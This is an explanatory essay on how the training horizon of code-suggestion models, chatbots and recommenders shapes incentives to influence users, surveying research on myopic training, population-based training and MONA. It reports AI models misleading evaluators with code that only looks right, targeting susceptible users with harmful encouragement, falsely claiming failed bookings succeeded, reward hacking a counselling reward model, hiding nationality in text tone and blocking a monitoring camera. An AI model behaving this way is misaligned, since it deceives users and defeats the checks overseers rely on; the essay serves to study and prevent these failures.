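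Overselling works because the user reads a suggestion before deciding whether to press Tab, so the suggestion can change the judgement that determines its own reward. Carroll and colleagues show why this order matters with the example of Bob, whom a single exposure turns into a conspiracy theorist. Leaving Bob alone yields more reward if he scores that step by his earlier standards, but influencing him yields more, even at a horizon of 1, if he scores it afterwards, as a believer. Carroll and colleagues compare the second case to the usual training of chatbots on human preferences, where people also rate replies after reading them. A reply can then get a higher rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

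### Clickbait

In Carroll and colleagues' example of influence that raises reward immediately, a recommender can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher reward than news the first time, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and rewards from that user are lower from then on. With a horizon of 1, the system shows clickbait to any user who isn't yet disillusioned. With a longer horizon, it shows news because the later losses outweigh the initial gain.

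The exception is the last step of a session, where clickbait is still the best choice because it can't reduce any later reward. The right-hand column of the table above shows the same effect for suggestions. Session training leaves the last suggestion with a horizon of 1, which matters if the model can predict that a session is about to end, for instance because the programmer is writing a summary of the day's changes. Carroll and colleagues also analyse a system that looks a fixed number of steps ahead at every step. In the clickbait example, this system always shows news if it looks at least two steps ahead.

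They also warn against simply lengthening the horizon until clickbait disappears. A recommender might be able to make users addicted, which raises reward only after many steps, and a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait could be long enough to reward addiction too.

The two-state example shows how narrow the range between these problems can be. Let the model choose between plain suggestions, oversold ones and the habit-forming one that permanently changes the user 5% of the time. The best opening suggestion depends on the horizon and on how reliably users notice overselling:

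| Best opening suggestion | Horizon if users always notice overselling | Horizon if they notice it one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Plain | 2 to 11 | 9 to 12 |
| Habit-forming | 12 or more | 13 or more |

If the habit-forming suggestion worked every time, it would already be the best opening at a horizon of 2, and no horizon would favour an honest start. To choose a safe horizon, a developer would have to know how quickly users lose trust and how quickly they form habits. These speeds probably differ between users and kinds of influence, so a single horizon may not suit all of them.

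### Code that looks right

The closest evidence on code comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In a pilot study, evaluators mostly judged a program by writing two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues therefore trained a small coding model with a reward of 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Ten students with programming experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

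After training, the share of programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so students found them harder to read and relied more on tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test a student wrote, whereas those from the original model usually failed the first one.

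Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they hadn't become careless. The model also couldn't have gained from changing anyone's later responses, because each program earned its own reward and no people took part in the training. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing all the tests, correctness improved and wrong programs misled students far less often. This suggests that the narrow reward was the cause, and a longer horizon over the same two tests would not have made the reward broader.

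With only ten students, the size of the effect is uncertain. Nine of them made more errors after the training, and the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbots trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model far behind today's, with other language models playing the users. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then held the next round of conversations.

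| Situation | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | To encourage harmful plans, such as drug use, that the user wanted to hear supported |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views |
| Booking a trip | 2 | To claim that a failed booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user was more likely to go ahead |

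The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with safety training and mostly behaved well. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too. The one-turn conversations had a horizon of 1, so cutting off later rewards didn't prevent it.

These results don't show whether the second turn increased the harm, because the two-turn conversations were about different things. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable. They attribute this to their training method and expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective.

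The therapy experiments also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Background notes hinted that these susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the notes for other users described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans and give everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

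Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped only partly. In the booking task, a second language model filtered out examples it judged harmful. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The second model caught this less often.

These results all depend on simulated users that Williams and colleagues set up to reward bad replies, and they describe the users' reactions in the risky-choice conversations as unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence that training finds such users if they exist, but they provide no evidence of how common such users are.

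### From chat replies to code suggestions

Wen and colleagues' experiment applies to code suggestions better than the chatbot results do. Programmers who accept a suggestion within seconds check it less thoroughly than a student with ten minutes and a test runner, so rewarding each accepted suggestion probably leaves at least as much room for code that only looks right. But a short completion is easier to check than a solution to a competition problem, and a programmer who runs the code will find some errors immediately.

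A line or two of grey text also leaves less room for flattery or argument than a chat reply. Mostly the code itself can make a suggestion look better, through reassuring names, tidy comments or error handling that hides a failure. An early GitHub model padded its completions with comments, which shows that training on single suggestions can produce surface features nobody asked for, though GitHub's account doesn't establish that the comments swayed anyone.

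Targeting requires some sign of who is susceptible, and a user's code could provide one, since beginners' code is often recognizable. Suppose overselling raises acceptance from 40% to 45% among the 2% of users who are susceptible, and lowers it to 38% among the rest. Overselling to everyone would reduce the overall rate to 38.1%, so training would discourage it. Overselling only to the 2% would increase the overall rate to 40.1%. A developer would hardly notice this increase, even though the affected users would accept an eighth more suggestions.

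None of these experiments measured whether people who had been misled once accepted more or fewer suggestions afterwards. They show that some influence still increases a model's reward at a horizon of 1, but not whether a longer horizon would prevent this with real programmers.

### The case for looking further ahead

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested the idea that a longer horizon would reduce clickbait. They cite a recorded talk from March 2019 by Minmin Chen of Google.

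*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the system behind the talk. The system chooses among millions of videos and learns from discounted returns based on signals such as clicks and watch time. Chen and colleagues report live experiments that improved users' long-term satisfaction. The methods they present as new are for learning from the logs of older recommenders and exploring unfamiliar videos, so the paper is better evidence that long-horizon training can work at this scale than that the horizon caused the improvement.

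*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. A recommender trained on the discounted return of a session was slightly worse than supervised models at retrieving the items in standard tests, but it scored better on every estimate of long-term value. It was also less likely than one of the supervised models to retrieve items with bad long-term results. The estimates came from logged data and a model of user feedback, and they measured much the same quantity that only the session-trained recommender had been trained to maximise. They are therefore evidence for the longer horizon only to the extent that the session return measures what users value.

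Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference training teaches chatbots to please the user in the next turn, even if this leaves the user worse off over the following days or weeks. Raters tend to prefer replies that validate them, but a user in trouble may need a reply that doesn't. Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer an optional mode trained and evaluated on outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. They acknowledge that such delayed outcomes are hard to train on, which makes engagement a tempting substitute.

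Their argument concerns personal advice. They think immediate judgements work well where success is visible at once, as with working code. Wen and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that example, because students often couldn't tell within ten minutes whether a program worked.

### Judging a reply after its consequences

A developer can delay judging an action and still credit it only for its own results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. A customer who wants, say, an 8K television must choose among three products whose features only the assistant can see. They scored the outcome at −1 if the product lacked the required feature and at 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

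One model learned from ratings given right after the conversation. Its ratings rose during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero, because the model learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The other model learned from ratings the judge gave only after a simulation showed whether the product met the customer's requirement.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two assistants, with these averages:

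| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

People rated the honest and misleading assistants almost identically before they saw the outcome, so a company that measured only immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. This is good evidence that people rate misleading advice well until they see the result, although the shopping was imaginary and participants were shown the truth in a way they could not miss.

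Judging a suggestion by what happens after the user accepts it can remove the incentive to oversell, even when the reward covers only that suggestion. Suppose overselling raises acceptances by five percentage points, but the user later undoes all the extra ones. If the reward treats an undone acceptance like a rejection, the oversold suggestion has an expected reward of 0.40 × 0.75 − 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, the same as the plain one. If the penalty for an undone acceptance is 0.75 instead of 0.25, the expected reward falls to 0.125. This works only for flaws discovered before the reward is final, and judging by outcomes can also reward a model for influencing those outcomes.

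### The same exploits over several turns

A longer horizon removes a trick only if the trick lowers later rewards. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues report an experiment in which tricks mostly didn't lower later rewards. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a mental health counsellor. The reward came from a second model, trained on clinical psychologists' judgements to predict which reply a psychologist would prefer. They used MindEval, a separate benchmark of support conversations, to check whether the counsellor was really improving.

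In single-turn training, the counsellor wrote one reply to an existing conversation and got a reward for that reply alone. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and many replies ended with a question that offered two options. By the end of training, more than 90% of replies showed at least one of 20 such habits.

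For multi-turn training, the counsellor wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply in light of the preceding conversation, and every reply received credit for the average score. This is a session return on a small scale. Baldo and colleagues had some reason to hope it would help, because a reward model given three replies in a row that start with "Okay" might score a fourth one lower.

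MindEval scores still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, much as in single-turn training. Some of the exploits were also the same, including stacking several questions into one reply and asking questions that offered a choice of options. The reward model that overrated these replies in the first turn also scored the later turns, so averaging over four turns mostly repeated its mistakes.

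Retraining the reward model on examples of the exploits didn't solve the problem either. The counsellor found mostly different exploits, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell. The most successful remedy used another language model to look for new exploits during training and penalise them. This raised the final MindEval score from 3.37 to 3.80 in single-turn training and kept the score high in multi-turn training.

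Baldo and colleagues' reward model stayed fixed throughout each training run, so its rewards couldn't fall as a disappointed user's would. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the clickbait example, where the longer horizon works because disillusioned users give lower rewards. Either situation could apply to suggestion models. If a programmer discovers an oversold suggestion during the session and becomes more sceptical, the session return falls. If the flaw surfaces a month later, or nobody traces it to the suggestion, the user keeps accepting at the higher rate. Each oversold suggestion then earns 0.20 instead of 0.15, so overselling increases the return at every horizon.

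## Why training set to be short-sighted may still reward influence

γ applies only to the algorithm that updates the model after each reward, but the case for myopic training also assumes that setting it to 0 makes the whole training process short-sighted. Developers usually run an *outer loop* around that algorithm, a slower process that tunes settings or decides which version of the model to keep, and this process may take later rewards into account. To find out when that matters, Krueger and colleagues built two very small tests. In each, a learner can improve its later scores by giving up some of its present score, and it passes if it doesn't learn to do so.

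### Two small tests

In the first test, the learner forecasts two random numbers in every round, and training penalises the squared errors. Both numbers average 0, so the best forecast for each is 0. However, if the forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Forecasting 0 for both then gives an average penalty of 2 per round. A forecast just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the current round's average penalty but lowers the next round's by 1, so a learner that always does this has an average penalty of about 1.25.

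The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. In each round it cooperates or defects, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Constant defection therefore averages −0.5 per round, while constant cooperation averages 0. A learner with γ = 0 gets no credit for the next round, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it works like the habit-forming suggestion, which gives up 0.10 now and raises later rewards.

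Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and tunes settings such as the learning rate. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, including both what they have learned and their settings, and then randomly changes the settings a little. Each learner's score was its result on the last step of the interval.

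With this outer loop, large populations often failed both tests, even though each learner still updated itself with γ = 0. Populations failed more often when they were larger, because they were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and when intervals were shorter, because this allowed more rounds of selection.

### Why selection favoured cooperation

One cause is that selection covers a longer period than a single update. On the last step of an interval, a learner that has been cooperating scores 0 if it cooperates again, while one that has been defecting scores −0.5 if it defects again, so selection copies the cooperator. To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues tried a different outer loop, which adjusted the learner to raise its total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

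But population-based training also failed with an interval of one step, so something else must contribute. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection responds to a correlation, in that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, which raises its reward now. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once, and selection copies it. But after its first defection, each defector earns −0.5 because its previous move was also to defect. By the third round both defectors score below the cooperators, and selection starts to replace them.

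This kind of correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with γ = 0, which here means keeping a running average of the reward for each move. The learner chose the move with the higher average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. In 3 of 5 runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5. But this learner tends to repeat its last move, so most of its defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. The two averages can then be almost equal, and the learner keeps returning to cooperation.

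The Q-learning result is fragile. In a larger set of runs, 10 of 30 failed by learning to cooperate, and this required starting the learner with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that memory, it always learned to defect. Once cooperation set in, though, it lasted through runs of 50,000 steps.

A suggestion model trained on old logs could run into the same problem. Take the invented user whose habit of accepting fades, with a 50% chance after each suggestion of becoming careful again. Suppose the log covers two earlier versions of the model that made equally many suggestions. In one, 90% were habit-forming, and in the other 10%. In the long run, the average rewards would be:

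| Log | Habit-forming suggestions | Plain suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Version with 90% habit-forming | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Version with 10% habit-forming | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Both versions together | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Plain suggestions earn more reward than habit-forming ones within each version, but habit-forming ones earn more in the combined log because most of them come from the version that had already made its users more likely to accept suggestions. A model trained on the combined log with γ = 0 would learn to make more habit-forming suggestions, unless the data also identified the version or the user state. Cursor's method avoids this particular problem because it learns only from responses to the current version.

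### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click, and the site put an article drawn from those predictions in the top position. When a user saw that article, users of the same type became more interested in its topic. They also came back more or less often, depending on how much they liked the topic.

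The users therefore changed under every training method, and after a few hundred steps a single type usually made up almost the whole audience. Population-based training, which used 20 recommenders and selected for accuracy every ten steps, made the predictions more accurate and sped up both kinds of change. It also shifted users' interests further overall.

Faster learning might explain some of this, since a recommender that learns sooner also starts to affect users sooner. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with population-based training had changed their users more than the others when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This supports the explanation that selection rewarded the change, at least for recommenders accurate enough to benefit from it. The pattern held only when the audience started out evenly mixed and its make-up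 changed faster than its interests. The researchers also decided how the simulated users would react, so the size of the effect in the simulation is weak evidence of its size on a real site.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to remove the incentive that selection reveals. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, moving after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, and gains no advantage in the ranking.

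This worked in both small tests. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of plain learners, except with ten learners and an interval of one step, where it still reached up to 20%. Q-learning no longer settled on cooperation in any run.

With population-based training, context swapping had no clear effect on how fast or how far users changed on the simulated news site. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the audiences diverge, so a recommender that has adapted to one may be wrong for the next.

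For a suggestion model, the equivalent would be to choose the version at random for every suggestion instead of once for every user. Google's comparison group for search ads, whose members changed every day, was a slower form of this. Choosing for every suggestion exposes all versions to the same mix of user states, so a version gets no advantage from having made users more accepting. But the test would still favour overselling, because a version isn't penalised for having disappointed users earlier. The method would probably work poorly for a model that adapts to each user's project over several days.

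### Outer loops in a suggestion product

The closest thing to population-based training in a suggestion product is choosing between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub evaluates a checkpoint every 100 training steps on 19 examples. Further tests eliminate some candidates, and the rest go into A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. GitHub then looks at the measures it wants to improve and at guardrails, which are measures that a release shouldn't make worse.

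Whether this process rewards influence is unknown, but the two-state example shows how it could. Suppose one candidate makes plain suggestions, and the other makes habit-forming ones that each have a 5% chance of permanently changing a careful user. Over the first ten suggestions per user, the acceptance rate is 40% for the plain version and 36% for the habit-forming one. Over the first 200, about two weeks' use at 20 suggestions per working day, it is still 40% for the plain version but 57% for the habit-forming one. Developers choosing by acceptance rate would pick the plain version after a short test and the habit-forming one after a two-week test, even if training used γ = 0 throughout.

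Selection can only act on differences that already exist, and a company tests few candidates. Suppose five candidates differ in how much they influence users, but these differences affect the test result only a tenth as much as differences in quality. If influence and quality are unrelated and normally distributed, the winner will on average be only about 0.12 standard deviations more influential than a typical candidate. This could add up over many releases if each is trained from the last winner. But a handful of releases a year is still very weak selection compared with Krueger and colleagues' populations of up to 1,000 learners.

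A/B tests can also reward a change in what users attempt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example with two email-writing models. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds with 70% of difficult requests and the old one with only 30%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to try something difficult next. In the second round, 8 in 9 of the requests it receives are difficult, compared with 1 in 9 for the old model. Over both rounds, the new model succeeds on 81.1% of requests and the old one on 86.7%, even though the new model is better.

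Li separates such a result into a performance effect and a composition effect, which resemble the two parts of the gradient. The new model would do 4.4 percentage points better on the old model's second-round requests, but the shift to difficult requests lowers its success rate by 15.6 points, for a net loss of 11.1. Selecting models on acceptance could therefore favour one that keeps programmers on routine code, even though its individual suggestions are no better. Li recommends reporting results separately for important types of task.

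Longer tests give such changes more weight. Companies sometimes discard the first days of a test because users react to the novelty, but Li points out that these are also the days when both groups' requests are most alike. But a test that is too short may miss real improvements, because people who learned to avoid difficult requests with the old model need time to discover that the new one can handle them.

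Engineers are also part of the outer loop. Cursor's engineers changed Composer's reward because they saw in users' sessions that the share of responses with edits was falling. Pay and promotion can affect which changes engineers look for. *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation* (Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi, 2026) says that people who develop new features at online platforms also choose what to test, and that companies typically reward them for the measured effect. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) reports that teams at Amazon ran fewer but more precise tests after one part of the company stopped judging them on raw results. Neither paper is about influence on users. But if evaluation rules affect which ideas teams pursue, a team judged on acceptance over several weeks has a reason to keep any change that raises it, including one that works by making users less careful.

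These processes differ in whether they compare versions on separate users, and for how long:

| Process | Separate users for each version? | Could it reward influence that raises later acceptance? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on a fixed set of examples | No live users | No |
| Choosing a version at random for each suggestion | No | No |
| Choosing a checkpoint by an A/B test | Yes | Yes, if the gain comes before the test ends |
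| Engineers changing the reward after A/B tests | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Releasing a new version to everyone | No | Not by comparison, but pooled logs may mislead |

Meta's week-long comparisons of its social chatbots meet the condition most clearly. Cursor's two-hour cycle for Tab doesn't meet it, because each new version serves users whom earlier versions have already influenced.

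### When the score covers more than one step

A loop with the same effect can form without competing versions. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that predicts how long a user's session will last after each possible recommendation and shows the one with the highest prediction. YouTube used session watch time this way in 2016. The system chooses one item at a time and doesn't plan. But the company deploys it, collects new data and retrains the predictor. This cycle is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, the cycle ends at the policy that full long-horizon training would find.

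Suppose a programmer starts accepting suggestions readily only after two habit-forming ones in a row. At first the predictor predicts little benefit from the first, because the old model rarely follows it with a second. But if a few users got the second by chance, the data may show that it leads to many acceptances. The retrained model then makes the second suggestion whenever it can, so in the next round of data the first leads to more acceptances too. Each round of retraining can extend the sequence by one step.

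Carroll and colleagues note that real systems differ from this picture, because long-term predictions are hard to get right, users change for other reasons, and companies filter the results. They conclude that the effective horizon of such a system may be best thought of as the longest horizon among the metrics it optimizes. If a developer trains each suggestion on predicted session acceptance, the model therefore has a session-long horizon, whatever the value of γ.

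### Users who change although nothing rewards it

Repeated retraining on a short-term measure, by contrast, can change users a great deal without moving towards the change that would improve the score most. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's idea of a stable point comes from an earlier paper with the same title, *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). That paper compares a stable point with the *performative optimum*, the model that scores best once people have reacted to it.

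One of the paper's examples, a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, can be adapted to a filter for suggestions. Suppose that when the filter forecasts 50% for everyone, half of a tool's users accept 70% of suggestions and the other half accept 30%. Forecasts above 50% raise acceptance, perhaps because the editor displays those suggestions more prominently, and forecasts below 50% lower it. In both cases, acceptance changes by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. Training minimises the squared error of the forecasts.

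For the first group, the first retraining raises the forecast to 70%. Acceptance then rises to 74%, so the next retraining raises the forecast to 74%, and acceptance rises to 74.8%. Both settle at 75%, where more retraining changes nothing. The performative optimum is a forecast of 83.3%, although these users would then accept only 76.7% of suggestions. The average squared error still falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because the higher forecast makes the users more predictable.

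Retraining never produces the exaggerated forecast, because an accurate forecast always scores better with the current users. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to make users more predictable is present but hidden. Even so, training has had the side effect of raising the first group's acceptance by five percentage points and lowering the second group's by the same amount.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the penalty is sufficiently well behaved and people react weakly enough to changes in the model. If people react strongly, retraining may never settle. In another of the paper's examples, people always do the opposite of what the model predicts, so retraining switches between two predictions forever.

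They also prove, under similar conditions, that stable points lie close to the optimum when reactions are weak. So when users are hard to influence, it makes little difference whether the process optimizes for influence. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases where retraining converges to a stable point that is the worst model of all once people have reacted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

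Carroll and colleagues define incentives for influence to include side effects that every optimal policy has. They give the example of an objective that rewards a system only for acting at random. The random actions might still change people's preferences in a regular way. Carroll and colleagues would count this as an incentive, whereas earlier work usually called it an accident. They use the broad definition because changes that nobody rewarded can still harm people.

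The narrower sense is more useful for choosing a remedy. Suppose picking up the model's style started to make users accept fewer later suggestions instead of more. If training rewards the change in users, the model should gradually stop causing it. If the change is a side effect of per-suggestion training, the model will keep causing it, because later acceptances never affected its reward. Shortening the horizon or swapping users between versions can help only if training rewards the change.

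### Short-sighted training and long-range aims

Even fully short-sighted training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. Setting γ to 0 means that training counts only the immediate reward for each step, but it doesn't determine how the model chooses its suggestions. If the score for a single step includes a forecast of distant results, such as a bonus for predicted renewal, a model may score best by working out what its suggestions will lead to over many steps. Training with γ = 0 then strengthens that kind of reasoning.

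The link between the two kinds of training is exact. Let M(s, a) be any score for making suggestion a to a user in state s. The same suggestions are then optimal for a learner with a long horizon and the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the user's next state and the maximum is over the next suggestions a′. Take the habit-forming suggestion that always works and never wears off, with γ = 0.9. A plain suggestion to a careful user scores 0.15, so its converted reward is 0.15 − 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.015. The habit-forming one scores 0.05 and leads to a state where every suggestion scores 0.35, so its converted reward is 0.05 − 0.9 × 0.35 = −0.265. When the learner adds up discounted future rewards, it gets back the original values of 0.15 and 0.05, and it chooses the plain suggestion despite its long horizon. Whether influence increases the total therefore depends on the reward and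 the horizon together.

Some defenders of myopic training accept that it probably won't produce short-sighted thinking, but value it because it limits how a model can exploit mistakes in the reward function. A learner with a long horizon can give up reward for many steps to reach a situation where such a mistake earns it more reward. With γ = 0, it can exploit only mistakes in the score for the present step, so small errors are less likely to have severe results. Critics answer that a judge must forecast distant consequences well to train a capable model this way. While forecasting, the judge may be swayed by the outputs the model would produce later, and may then approve the first step towards them.

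The objection is weaker when the reward is only whether the user accepts this suggestion, with no forecast. Even then, training doesn't penalise a long-range aim that doesn't affect present acceptance. The model could have picked up such an aim in earlier training for other tasks, and acceptance data wouldn't reveal it.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the period for which training rewards it. This applies to long training episodes and to short ones designed to encourage long-term optimization. By that argument, a completion model trained only on acceptance is less likely to develop such goals than a coding agent that gets one score per action for its predicted effect on a month-long project, although a developer could truthfully describe both as trained with γ = 0.

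## Removing the incentive by other means than a short horizon

Setting γ to 0 takes away the credit for influencing users, but it also takes away the credit for planning ahead. Suppose a model can offer a quick fix, a well-named helper function or a habit-forming suggestion. Users accept the helper function slightly less often than the quick fix, but it makes the next few suggestions easier to get right. The habit-forming suggestion makes users check less. With the Cursor rewards, the values might be:

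| Suggestion | Own reward | Later reward through better code | Later reward through a changed user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Helper function | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Habit-forming suggestion | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Per-suggestion training favours the quick fix and session training favours the habit-forming suggestion, but neither favours the helper function, which is probably the best of the three for the user. To keep the 0.12 without the 0.20, a developer can have a reviewer assess each suggestion's likely later effects, exclude reward that the model gets by changing the user, or penalise the model for changing users.

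### How much foresight is worth

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding each reply on its own makes assistants passive, because a clarifying question helps only later in the conversation. They had a language model play the user for a few more turns after each possible reply, then scored the whole conversation on task success, length and interactivity. A small model trained this way did 18.5% better on average at editing documents, writing code and solving maths problems than the same model prompted to ask questions. On the coding tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and the work took 10.4% less time.

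Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the horizon, since the other assistants had no comparable training. But for document editing, Wu and colleagues also trained versions on immediate rewards, and the versions trained with a longer horizon did better.

Foresight may matter less when a model can test its code and try again. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) trained a model to revise programs over several rounds of feedback, with a separate reward for each round. It outperformed earlier methods. They argue that a good model can get from any faulty draft to correct code in one step. The formal version of this condition in *COBALT* (2026) is that no action may lose more than 1 point of total reward compared with the best one available.

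That condition may hold for code but not for users. In the overselling example, every later suggestion to a disappointed user earns 0.10 less reward, so an early mistake loses more reward in a longer session. A short horizon probably does little harm for self-contained code that tests can check, and more when the model has to find out what the user wants or prepare for later work.

### Approval in place of later rewards

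Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to keep the short horizon and let an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* in state *s* with the highest

r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with an approval reward, the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later:

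r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A model trained this way can still carry out long plans, but the overseer has to see the point of each step.

Their Theorem 3.1 uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, to show which parts of the future the model has an incentive to control. The model has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state affects the next state and a reward, so the incentive covers all later states and rewards. With MONA, it covers only the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the approval. The model therefore has an incentive to influence the user's impression of the present suggestion and the overseer's opinion, but not how careless the user is an hour from now.

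The most relevant of their three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model. For each programming problem, the model wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was mainly the share of those tests that it passed. The first model could cheat by writing correct tests so easy that poor code would pass. Such tests resemble habit-forming suggestions because both make the judgement of the next step more lenient.

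With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, held-back tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the held-back tests. Both methods used the same scores, and both models tried easy tests during training, but MONA didn't reward the model's tests based on the code's later score. The pattern held across ten runs of each method. The size of the gap is hard to generalise because the researchers had prompted the model to program badly at first so that training could improve it.

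Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in a small grid world. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push two boxes in and score twice. With a horizon of 1 and accurate approval, the agent did the task as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

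A developer can choose a setting between MONA and ordinary training by using *M-step* optimization, which counts the rewards over the next M steps and then adds the overseer's approval of the state reached. The end-of-session bonus that Mazoure and colleagues use has the same form, except that it comes from logs of what users did later. A horizon of three suggestions would credit the helper function with its effect on the next two, but it would also reward any influence that works within three suggestions.

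Farquhar and colleagues warn that a shorter horizon doesn't guarantee less cheating. If setting up a trick happens to earn reward by itself, a short-sighted model can set it up by accident and then exploit it. They also construct a decision problem in which an agent with a horizon of 1 ends with 91 points and an agent with a horizon of 2 ends with −91.

### Why approval must not depend on what happened

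In another experiment, a model processes loan applications in two steps. It rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the nationality in the text, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, but MONA did not.

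The researchers then replaced the overseer's forecast with an observed result. A frozen model decided on each rewritten application, and the reward for that decision served as approval. The horizon was still 1, but the model again learned to convey nationality through tone.

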